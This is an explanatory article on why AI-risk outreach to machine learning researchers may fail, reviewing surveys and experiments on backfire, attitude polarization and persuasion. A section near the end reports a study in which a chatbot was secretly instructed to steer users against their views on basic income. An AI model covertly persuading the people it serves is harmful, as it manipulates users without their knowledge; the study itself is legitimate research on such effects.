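# Backfire effects, reactance and identity-protective cognition as explanations of why AI risk outreach to machine learning researchers fails

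## What it means for outreach to fail

Machine learning (ML) researchers design and study computer programs that learn from data, including the large language models behind chatbots. For years, a loose group of advocates, some of them ML researchers, has tried to persuade the rest of the profession that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as grave as human extinction, and that researchers should take the possibility seriously or do something about it. These efforts are called outreach. Some researchers have been persuaded, while others have responded with indifference or open hostility.

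People often explain the cold receptions with three ideas from psychology. The backfire effect occurs when a correction or piece of evidence leaves people believing the opposing claim more than they would have without it. Reactance is a motivational state that arises when a person feels that a freedom is under threat, and psychologists measure it as anger and negative thoughts. Identity-protective cognition is reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group that matters to one's sense of self. Using any of these to explain a failure requires knowing what kind of failure occurred, because people use "failure" for at least five different outcomes.

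### The message and the audience

The best-known short version of the message is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023. Its signatories, including hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies, hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Longer versions also give a reason, and a common one comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that with a highly capable system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", so a small mistake in specifying a goal could have very large consequences.

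Most ML researchers do not name alignment or existential risk as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 4,260 responses that AI preprint authors gave in June and July 2024. Only 9% of respondents thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse and 8.8% misinformation. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will pursue what people want and stay under their direction, drew 4.0% of answers and existential risk 3.4%, both fewer than hype (5.1%).

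The 3.4% is not the share who think the risk is real, since a person can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about disinformation. In an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about probability directly. They questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%, or 10% under one of the other wordings. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this method treats researchers as though their job gave them a special ability to forecast, and that the organisation behind the survey has a focus on existential risk. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Forecasting ability matters less for judging outreach,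 where the question is what researchers think, whether or not they are right.

The answers also vary widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to one of the 2023 wordings and found a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. An advocate addressing a room of ML researchers is probably talking to some people who think the idea is nonsense and a few who are more alarmed than the advocate.

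Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023, when 35% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two questions differ, so the gap is only weak evidence of a trend.

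### Five outcomes

Suppose an advocate emails an essay on AI risk to a thousand ML researchers and nothing visible happens.

When outreach to machine learning researchers fails, the most likely explanation is that few of them read it. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors to take part in their survey, sent two reminders, and received about one usable response for every 23 invitations. An unsolicited essay is unlikely to do much better. Outreach that goes unread has failed, but backfire effects, reactance and identity-protective cognition do not explain that failure.

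Other recipients read and understand the essay but don't change their views. They may have heard the argument years ago, think they have found a flaw in it, or already agree with it. If they don't reply, the sender can't distinguish them from the people who deleted the email.

Some recipients do raise their estimate of the risk, but only a little, say from 5% to 7%. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the advocate hoped for. An advocate who wanted converts will be disappointed, and will probably never learn of the shift, because people seldom report a change of two percentage points.

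Outreach can also damage the messenger's standing. A reader may keep the same estimate of the risk but conclude that the sender does not understand machine learning, which puts the next message from the same source at a disadvantage. A reader can also become more worried about AI while thinking less of the advocate. Advocates may lack credibility from the start. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents had the general public in mind, but an advocate from outside the field could easily fall under the same suspicion.

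Last, the essay may lead a reader to think the risk is smaller than they would have thought if they had never received the email. Only this kind of failure is backfire. An angry reply does not establish it, because a researcher who put the risk at 1% last week may write a furious post and still put it at 1% today.

Backfire is an outcome, whereas reactance and identity-protective cognition are possible causes. Either of them could just as well leave a reader annoyed but unmoved. Backfire can also occur without either cause. A reader who had vaguely assumed that good arguments for AI risk existed might reasonably lower their estimate of the risk after receiving a poor argument from a prominent advocate.

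### Why a control group is needed

Backfire is defined by comparison with what a person would have believed without the message, which nobody can observe once the person has read it. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to receive the message or not. Because only chance determines who is in each group, the average outcome among those who did not receive the message estimates what the average would have been among those who did, had they not received it. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the treatment effect.

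Comparing the same people before and after a message is easier, but it can misjudge the message's effect and even get its direction wrong. In the invented figures below, researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe twice, a month apart, and half of them hear a talk in between.

| Invented case | Heard the talk | Did not hear it | Before-and-after change | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
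| Month of news that AI progress is stalling | 10% → 8% | 10% → 6% | −2 points | +2 points |
| Month of news about an alarming AI accident | 10% → 13% | 10% → 15% | +3 points | −2 points |

The talk kept the audience's estimates from falling as far as they otherwise would have in the first month, and from rising as far in the second. A survey of the audience alone would show only the fall and the rise, so anyone relying on it would get both effects backwards and report that the talk backfired in the first month and worked in the second.

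Surveying people shortly before and after an event mostly rules out outside news as the cause of any change, but other problems remain. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk by Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. There was no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may feel some pressure to report a higher number just after hearing a case for one. Also, 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first form have no matching second one, and if unimpressed people left early, the measured rise is too large. Of the ten attendees who called their prior exposure to the topic "expert level", two lowered their estimates and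 none raised them. This is weak evidence of backfire among experts, because if rises and falls were equally likely, two people who changed their estimates would both lower them a quarter of the time.

### How large an experiment has to be

Random assignment removes bias but not noise, and estimates of AI risk are very noisy. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs. Write *d* for the true difference between the two groups' averages, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). Then

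people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that when there is no difference, an experimenter will wrongly report one 1 time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling error in both groups' averages.

Kauk puts the standard deviation of the 2023 answers at 23 percentage points. A message that raises the average estimate by 10 points therefore has *d* ≈ 0.43, and detecting it takes about 85 people per group. For 5 points, *d* is about 0.22 and the study needs roughly 340 per group, or 680 in all. At one usable response per 23 invitations, that means writing to about 16,000 researchers. For 2 points the total is about 4,200, nearly the whole sample that O’Donovan and colleagues collected from almost 100,000 invitations.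 Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand and adjusting for it lowers these numbers, by a lot if people's answers are stable, but people may then repeat their first estimate to be consistent.

A small experiment can miss a backfire effect as easily as it can miss a benefit. With 50 people per group, an experimenter can reliably detect only shifts of about 13 points or more, so a null result could mean that the message did nothing, helped a little or backfired a little.

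An average can also hide backfire. If a message moves half of its readers up by 5 points and the other half down by 5, the average treatment effect is zero, although half the readers experienced backfire. To detect this, an experimenter has to predict which readers will move in which direction, perhaps splitting them into industry and academia, and compare the treatment effects in the two groups. Detecting a difference of a given size between two treatment effects takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a single effect of that size. Backfire among ML researchers is also hard to detect on the probability scale, because at least half of the 2023 respondents gave 5% or less, and someone at 2% can drop by only 2 points.

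### Belief, attitude and behaviour

The outcome discussed so far is a belief, which is something a person takes to be true, expressed here as a probability. Two other outcomes are attitude and behaviour. An attitude is how favourably a person regards something, such as safety research or a proposed regulation. Behaviour is what the person does, such as reading a second paper, signing a letter or changing research topic. Outreach can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another.

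In the 2023 survey, for example, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field after reading a summary of Russell's argument. On another question, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Yet researchers did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. These views can be consistent, since 57% also thought it was harder than other problems, and a person can think a problem is important, difficult and premature to work on. An advocate could be fairly content with these figures if the goal was agreement, but not if it was to change what researchers work on.

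Backfire concerns beliefs, and the corresponding effect on attitudes is called attitude polarization. It occurs when people hold an attitude more strongly after meeting arguments against it, or a mix of arguments for and against it, than they otherwise would. A researcher could accept that the risk is larger than they had thought and still become more opposed to regulating AI.

### Individuals and the field

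Advocates often judge outreach by the tone of the field's public debate, which is a poor guide to what individual researchers believe. Suppose that, of a hundred researchers, ten think the risk grave, ten think it absurd and eighty are somewhere in between. In a quiet year, two from each extreme and sixteen from the middle write about the subject, so a fifth of the writers hold extreme views. Then a widely publicised letter appears, and all twenty researchers at the extremes write something, along with the same sixteen from the middle. More than half of the writers now hold extreme views, so the debate has become more divided even though nobody has changed their mind.

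Public statements can change what people say without changing what they believe, and some are designed to do so. The Center for AI Safety says it issued its statement partly because people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory, the AI researcher John Schulman, explained that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. A signature given for that reason shows what someone was willing to say in July 2026, but they may have believed it for years.

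Repeated surveys are better evidence of a field's views than impressions of its debates, but they can mislead about changes in individuals' views when different people answer each time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the average probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from AI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Two prominent open letters on AI safety came out between the surveys, but the drop does not show that they caused a profession-wide backfire, as a critic of such letters could claim. ChatGPT came out in the same period, and no comparable group of researchers went through the year without the letters. The sample also grew from 559 answers to 2,704, and the pool from two publication venues to six, although researchers from the old and new venues held similar views.

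## The backfire effect and its failed replications

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reports the best-known evidence for the backfire effect, which comes from a few experiments with American undergraduates. Other researchers have since looked for the effect in much larger samples and mostly failed to find it.

### The 2010 experiments

The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler ran the experiments online in 2005 and 2006 with students at a Catholic university in the Midwest. Each student read a mock news article in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also included a correction. The students then rated their agreement with a statement of the false belief, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

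The first experiment, with 130 students, concerned the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. The article described a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of a risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The corrected version added that an official US investigation, the Duelfer Report, had found that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles or active production programme. Across all the students, the correction made no difference. Among the 33 conservatives, however, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 13% and 22%.

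In 2006 Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording and added two new topics, using 197 students.

| False claim | Group expected to resist the correction | Effect of the correction on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| The same claim, simpler wording (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement fell |
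| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No detectable change |

A fifth experiment, on a claim about the war in Afghanistan from a Michael Moore film, appears only in a footnote because it produced no notable results. The paper therefore reports backfire in two of five experiments.

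Nyhan and Reifler proposed that those two cases arose because people argue back against unwelcome corrections. They look for objections to the correction and for reasons to keep their original view. Someone who searches hard enough may finish with more supporting reasons in mind than before, and so report a more extreme opinion. For example, a researcher who dismisses AI risk might ordinarily have two reasons ready. If an irritating outreach essay provoked them into thinking of five, and they discounted the essay's own arguments, they would come away more dismissive.

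Nyhan and Reifler did not ask the students what they were thinking, so the experiments contain no direct evidence that the students mentally argued against the corrections. Nyhan and Reifler considered a rival explanation, that conservatives distrusted the news media, but replied that distrust should lead people to ignore a correction rather than move away from it. In 2006 they also varied whether the articles came from the *New York Times* or Fox News, which made no detectable difference. They expected even unwilling readers to change their minds once contrary evidence was plentiful and clear.

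### Where the Iraq result came from

Thirty-three conservatives make two groups of about 16. By the rule of thumb given earlier, groups that small can reliably reveal only differences of a full standard deviation or more. Nyhan and Reifler got more out of their data by fitting one formula to all 130 students:

agreement = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*I* + β₃*CI* + β₄*K*

*C* is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the others. *I* is ideology, from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative), and *K* is political knowledge. According to the formula, the correction changes a student's agreement by β₁ + β₃*I*, so it backfires among conservatives if this sum is above zero when *I* is positive. The estimate of β₃ was positive and highly significant.

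A formula of this kind fits a straight line across all seven ideological categories, so it produces an estimate even for categories with hardly anyone in them. Kristin Sainani, a Stanford professor who co-hosts the statistics podcast Normal Curves, downloaded the original data, reproduced the published numbers and looked at the categories one at a time. The largest increase was among students who called themselves "conservative", whose average agreement was 2.8 for the five who did not read the correction and 4.2 for the five who did. The formula predicts a rise of more than one point for "very conservative" students, but the study had only four such students and none of them read the correction.

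The wording of the 2005 statement may matter as much as the small numbers. Students had to say whether Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American troops arrived. A student who thought the troops had found weapons had a reason to disagree, since those weapons had not been successfully hidden or destroyed. If that student then learned that none had been found, the obvious way to keep believing in the weapons would be to accept that Hussein had hidden or destroyed them. Agreement with the statement would then rise even if no more students believed that Iraq had weapons.

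The 2006 statement was simpler and produced no backfire. Nyhan and Reifler give the wording as one possible reason, because a simpler statement leaves less room for counterargument. They also suggest that conservatives had come to care less about the war, or had followed the Bush administration in justifying it on other grounds. To test whether caring about the war mattered, they looked separately at the 34 students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were right of centre. Among conservatives who named Iraq, the correction failed to reduce the false belief, and the estimate was in the direction of backfire but not statistically significant. Nyhan and Reifler concede that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

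### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2016) tested for backfire on a larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, running five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues. They chose polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely. Participants read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. In one example, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan claimed that Barack Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion, and the correction stated that the number of abortions had fallen steadily during Obama's first term.

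Wood and Porter concluded that none of the corrections they tested triggered backfire. *The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) reports that liberals' beliefs became significantly more accurate on 85% of the issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. Political loyalty made some difference to how well corrections worked, but did not reverse their effect.

The journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported that at an earlier stage of Wood and Porter's project, with 8,100 participants and 36 issues, a correction had backfired on only one issue, Iraqi weapons. The wording of the survey question is a more convincing explanation for this than chance. Wood and Porter had used Nyhan and Reifler's original question, which had already produced a backfire on the same issue. When they asked it in simpler words, the effect disappeared, as it had in 2006. Without this repetition, one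 backfire in 36 would not be surprising. Even if none of the corrections had any effect, about one would appear to backfire by chance at the usual 5% significance level, since half of all false positives point in the wrong direction.

People can argue against a correction, but they rarely talk themselves into a stronger belief by doing so. *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li's short summary of Wood and Porter's work, attributes this to effort, since most people would rather accept a correction than work out what is wrong with it. That explanation is less reassuring for advocates addressing ML researchers, who criticise technical claims for a living and might well make the effort.

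Tests of vaccine messages have had a similar history. In a nationally representative survey from 2012, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) compared a correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu with a message about the dangers of flu and with no message. The correction lowered the stated intention to get vaccinated among people who were already wary of vaccines. Strictly, this was an adverse effect on intended behaviour rather than a backfire in belief. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the experiment as part of a larger study of flu vaccines and did not find the effect. Haglin called for further studies to establish whether and under what conditions backfire occurs, a suitably modest conclusion from a single failed replication.

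Nyhan and Reifler then worked with their critics, Porter and Wood, on *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, which reports two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants saw realistic fact-checks of claims Donald Trump had made in a convention speech and a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters. This evidence against backfire is more credible because Nyhan and Reifler, who made the effect famous, helped to collect it. With Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, they have since obtained a similar result on an even more charged subject, finding that Trump supporters changed their views about fraud in the 2020 election when they saw fact-checks.

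### Opponents and supporters move the same way

Most of these experiments test the correction of a specific factual claim. In AI risk outreach, advocates must instead offer arguments and indirect evidence, because nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested something closer to this by giving people evidence or arguments about three disputed policies and measuring whether those who already disagreed moved further from the position they were shown.

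Before each experiment, the researchers recorded who supported and who opposed the policy. They then randomly assigned participants to material for the policy, material against it, or a comparison condition.

In the first experiment, 2,122 Americans from a nationally representative sample answered questions about gun control in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs, attributed to a fictitious academic article, suggesting that gun laws reduce deaths and assaults. Others saw graphs suggesting the reverse. In the second experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage, and in the third, 683 people read two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters crime.

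The table shows some of the results, adjusted for people's earlier answers or background. A plus sign means people moved towards supporting the policy, or towards believing that the death penalty deters crime.

| Outcome | Material shown | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws | In favour | +2 points | +1 point |
| | Against | −3 points | −7 points |
| Preferred hourly minimum wage | In favour | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
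| | Against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Belief that the death penalty deters crime (7-point scale, effect per study read) | In favour | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| | Against | −0.20 | −0.36 |

All twelve estimates have the sign one would expect from the material, although only seven differ from zero at the 5% level. Across the full set of outcomes, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign. The exception was a tiny, uncertain shift among supporters of gun control on an index of specific policies.

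Coppock uses the term parallel updating for cases where opposed groups move in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. On deterrence, replacing two studies against with two studies in favour moved both supporters and opponents by about one point. On the minimum wage, supporters moved more than twice as far as opponents. In the deterrence results, each group also moved further when the evidence went against its view, which is the opposite of backfire. This may be partly because people already near one end of a seven-point scale have little room to move further in that direction.

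Parallel updating can look like a failure to persuade. Suppose a talk raises one researcher's estimate of catastrophic risk from 2% to 5% and another's from 20% to 23%. Their estimates are still 18 percentage points apart, so an observer who judges the talk by whether it brought them closer together will conclude that it persuaded neither of them.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that these averages could hide backfire in some individuals. Such backfire could make opinions more spread out. The spread did not grow for gun control. For the minimum wage, it was greater in one of the groups that saw a video from each side than in the comparison group. That could be a sign of backfire, or it could just mean that some people moved further than others in the same direction.

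### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

Apparent backfire in individuals is often just inconsistency in their answers. People answer the same question somewhat differently on different days, depending on how they read it or what they have just been thinking about. If someone rates a false claim, reads a correction and then rates the claim higher, the increase alone does not show that the correction backfired.

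In an invented example, a correction lowers everyone's true belief by half a point, and each answer also contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The change from the first answer to the second contains two errors, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4 points. About 36% of people will give a higher rating after the correction, even though it worked on everyone. Averaging four statements with independent errors halves the error in each person's score and cuts the share to about 24%. A control group shows that these increases are not evidence of backfire, because about half of the people who read no correction will give a higher rating by chance alone.

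The same errors can mislead experimenters who select people for their extreme first answers. An unusually high estimate of AI risk is more likely than a typical one to contain a large upward error, so that person's next answer will probably be lower. An advocate who tracked only the most worried members of an audience could see their estimates drop after a talk even if it had no effect on them.

Comparing a corrected group with an uncorrected one avoids these mistakes, but noisy answers still make the difference between small groups unstable. Splitting the sample by ideology, party and how much people care about the issue gives an experimenter several chances to find a group in which the noise resembles backfire. In ten independent comparisons of groups that do not differ, the chance of at least one significant result in the wrong direction is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The backfire in the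 2010 experiments appeared only in subgroups.

Research on a second kind of backfire has run into similar problems. On this account, people who read that a myth is false may later remember the myth but forget that it was false, because repetition has made it familiar. Psychologists have often cited an unpublished experiment with a leaflet of myths and facts about flu. Sainani tracked down a copy and reported on Normal Curves that people who had read the leaflet rated their chance of getting vaccinated at 3.2 out of 9, compared with 3.1 for people who had not.

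In 2017 Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala reported that students believed vaccine myths more strongly a week after reading corrections, in an experiment with 30 students per group. Ecker and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and compared people's beliefs both with a control group's and with their own earlier answers. According to FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an entry in a database of replications, neither comparison showed a backfire effect. Advocates who publish lists of myths about AI risk probably don't need to worry much that repeating the myths will strengthen them.

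### A chatbot that argues with its users

The most recent large test used a conversation instead of a written correction. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

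One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. A second group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The other two groups had a conversation about autumn instead.

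The single open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on paying everyone $1,500 a month, as a ballot. By that measure, the conversation moved 21% of the vote, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 25 percentage points. The chatbot always argued against a participant's existing view if they had one, so backfire would have produced a negative number. Instead, people who had supported a basic income moved 0.42 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, and people who had opposed it moved 0.22.

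Participants rated the arguing chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than the autumn chatbot on "trying to persuade" them, and also thought it much more biased. People can change their minds even when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them and hold it against the speaker.

The secret campaign had much less effect, moving opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, or about 1 percentage point on the imaginary ballot. Forty percent of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and the rest usually saw only a couple of sentences about it in a conversation about something else. Even so, the group became slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. For outreach, the contrast suggests that having a proper conversation with a researcher matters a great deal, and that slipping the subject into other discussions may lose goodwill while barely changing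 anyone's mind.

It is unclear how far the 21 points would carry over to AI risk. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. The effect may also have been somewhat weaker among people with stronger opinions, although that result depended on the method of analysis. Velez and colleagues paid the participants and measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. ML researchers who have heard the case for AI risk many times have had longer to settle their opinions, and they are free to leave a conversation early.

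*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found no sign of backfire. In its experiments, a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views, in some cases for as long as 21 days, whereas backfire would have raised it.

### What a successful correction can leave unchanged

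Corrections may still not solve the problem they address. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, and 51% of Republicans, still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If corrections usually work, something else has to explain why false beliefs last so long.

In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) concludes that backfire is extremely rare in practice. He argues that journalists and other researchers greatly exaggerated the findings of the 2010 experiments. He gives more weight to three other reasons that misperceptions last: corrections seldom reach the people who hold the false belief, their effects fade, and politicians and friendly media keep repeating the original claim.

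Corrections can fail because they don't reach people or because their effects fade. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. After Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

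Some effects last longer. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present a favourable view of social media. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first and by 0.10 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained.

A correction can also change a belief without changing the attitudes or intentions that the belief seemed to support. The Trump supporters who accepted the fact-checks in 2016 were no less favourable to Trump afterwards. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) describe the same pattern for COVID-19 vaccines, where corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but didn't improve their attitudes to the vaccines or make them more willing to have one. People can accept a fact and still blame someone else for it, or decide that it doesn't matter much. They may also have had other reasons for their position, in which case keeping it is reasonable.

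If arguments backfired, advocates would do better to make fewer of them, but if arguments work and then fade, it makes sense to repeat them and to consider who repeats them. Nyhan recommends corrections from credible people in the audience's own political or professional community. He cites an experiment in which readers thought a former opponent of genetically modified crops made a stronger case for the crops when they knew he had changed his mind.

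A survey taken months after a talk cannot show whether the talk had no effect or had one that faded. Suppose a researcher's estimate of the risk rises from 2% to 4% during the talk, then returns to 2% after three months among colleagues who find the subject silly. Someone would have had to ask the researcher on the day of the talk to see that the argument had worked.

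## When hostile arguments strengthen an attitude

Most of the experiments described so far measured beliefs about facts. Advocates also want to change attitudes, such as how strongly a researcher opposes compulsory safety testing of AI models. An attitude may be harder to change than a factual belief, because no fact-check can settle it.

A researcher who opposes compulsory testing shows attitude polarization if an essay in favour of it makes them more firmly opposed, whatever they now believe about the risk of accidents. They show biased assimilation if they judge the essay to be weaker than an equally good one on their own side, though they may still end up less opposed to testing than they were. Experimenters find biased assimilation easily but polarization only occasionally.

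### The capital punishment study

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment. Guess and Coppock, who later repeated it, describe the procedure in detail. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, Lord and colleagues picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student saw a card with the result, then a longer account with criticisms.

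Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the one that did not, on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Lord and colleagues had switched which research method went with which conclusion, so a real difference in quality cannot explain these ratings. After reading everything, supporters reported that they had become 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents that they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

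At first, when the students had seen only the card with a study's result, both groups reported moving in the direction of that result. Opponents of capital punishment began to report moving away from the pro-deterrence study after they had read its details and the criticisms of it. Perhaps they needed those criticisms to reject the study, whereas ML researchers can usually supply their own.

Lord and colleagues argued that people accept welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically, so mixed evidence seems to support what they already thought. For example, if a welcome study strengthened someone's attitude by 2 points and an unwelcome one of equal quality weakened it by only 0.5, a person who read both would end up 1.5 points more extreme, but a person who read only the unwelcome study would end up 0.5 points less extreme. Outreach essays mostly argue for one side,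 so this biased assimilation alone would make them less persuasive but not counterproductive.

### Reported change and measured change

The political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, point out that Lord and colleagues (1979) asked students how their views had changed instead of measuring the views before and after. A committed supporter who answers such a question may just be restating which side they are on.

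Later experiments support this suspicion. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarization in people's reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), however, describes polarization after mixed evidence as real but infrequent. It counts people as polarizing only if they move from a moderate position to an extreme one, not if they start out neutral and form a moderate opinion.

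Guess and Coppock think the lack of a control group was the more serious flaw. Every student in 1979 read one study on each side, so nobody could tell what the students would have reported after reading something else. In Guess and Coppock's own death penalty experiment, 118 people received the same combination, and their answers closely matched the original pattern. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points better conducted than the other study, opponents rated it 2.8 points worse, and each group reported moving about 3 points further towards its own side.

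In the same experiment, however, Guess and Coppock found that supporters and opponents updated in parallel when they compared people who had read different combinations of studies. This held whether they used people's own reports of change or measured the change directly. If supporters tend to say they have become more supportive whatever they read, comparing supporters who read different studies cancels out the exaggeration.

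### Polarization among the knowledgeable

Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after people read political arguments, and found polarization. They suspected that earlier experimenters had missed it by using arguments too mild to provoke anyone, so they took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from the publications of campaign groups and political parties. They showed these to students at Stony Brook University in New York, 126 in one experiment and 136 in another. Each student rated four arguments for a policy and four against, and was told to be as objective as possible.

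The students rated arguments on their own side as stronger, especially if they knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue. These students also spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing arguments. When Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts, they made far more comments on the opposing arguments, nearly all of them critical. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) had also described how people examine an argument for longer if it conflicts with their beliefs, work harder to refute it, and then judge it to be weaker.

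To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge fitted a line to the students' attitudes, measured with six questions before and after the task:

later attitude = *a* + *b* × earlier attitude

If *b* is above 1, people who began on opposite sides ended up further apart. Among the most knowledgeable third of the students who rated affirmative action arguments, *b* was 1.27. Two such students who started 0.50 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would typically finish about 0.63 apart. Taber and Lodge expected polarization in twelve groups of students who were knowledgeable, committed or biased in handling the arguments, and found it in eleven. Students with little knowledge or weak opinions mostly did not polarize.

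Random errors in people's first answers tend to pull *b* below 1, which makes these results more impressive. But each group contained only about 40 students, and the threshold for significance was a lenient 10%. Taber and Lodge also had no group that answered the attitude questions twice without reading any arguments. Merely thinking about gun control for a while could make some people's answers more extreme, so they couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the arguments.

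### Arguments against what people care about most

By 2020, Wood and Porter, and then Guess and Coppock, had tested thousands of people for these effects without finding them. Defenders of the older theory could still reply that these studies had not tested the issues people care about most. Someone might give way on the minimum wage but become more stubborn when challenged on an issue they would march for.

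Guess and Coppock had a partial answer, because they had asked participants how important gun control was to them. They found a hint of backlash only among people who thought it unimportant, and that hint disappeared when they corrected for multiple comparisons. But an experiment on a single issue will always include many people who care more about something else.

Yamil Velez, who later ran the chatbot experiment on basic income, did a doctorate at Stony Brook in the tradition of Taber and Lodge. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez recalls being surprised during the pandemic that people's beliefs kept moving towards the evidence, and wanting to test the Stony Brook theory under the conditions most favourable to it. This meant asking each person what they cared about and then arguing against it. Writing thousands of individual arguments was impractical until language models could do it.

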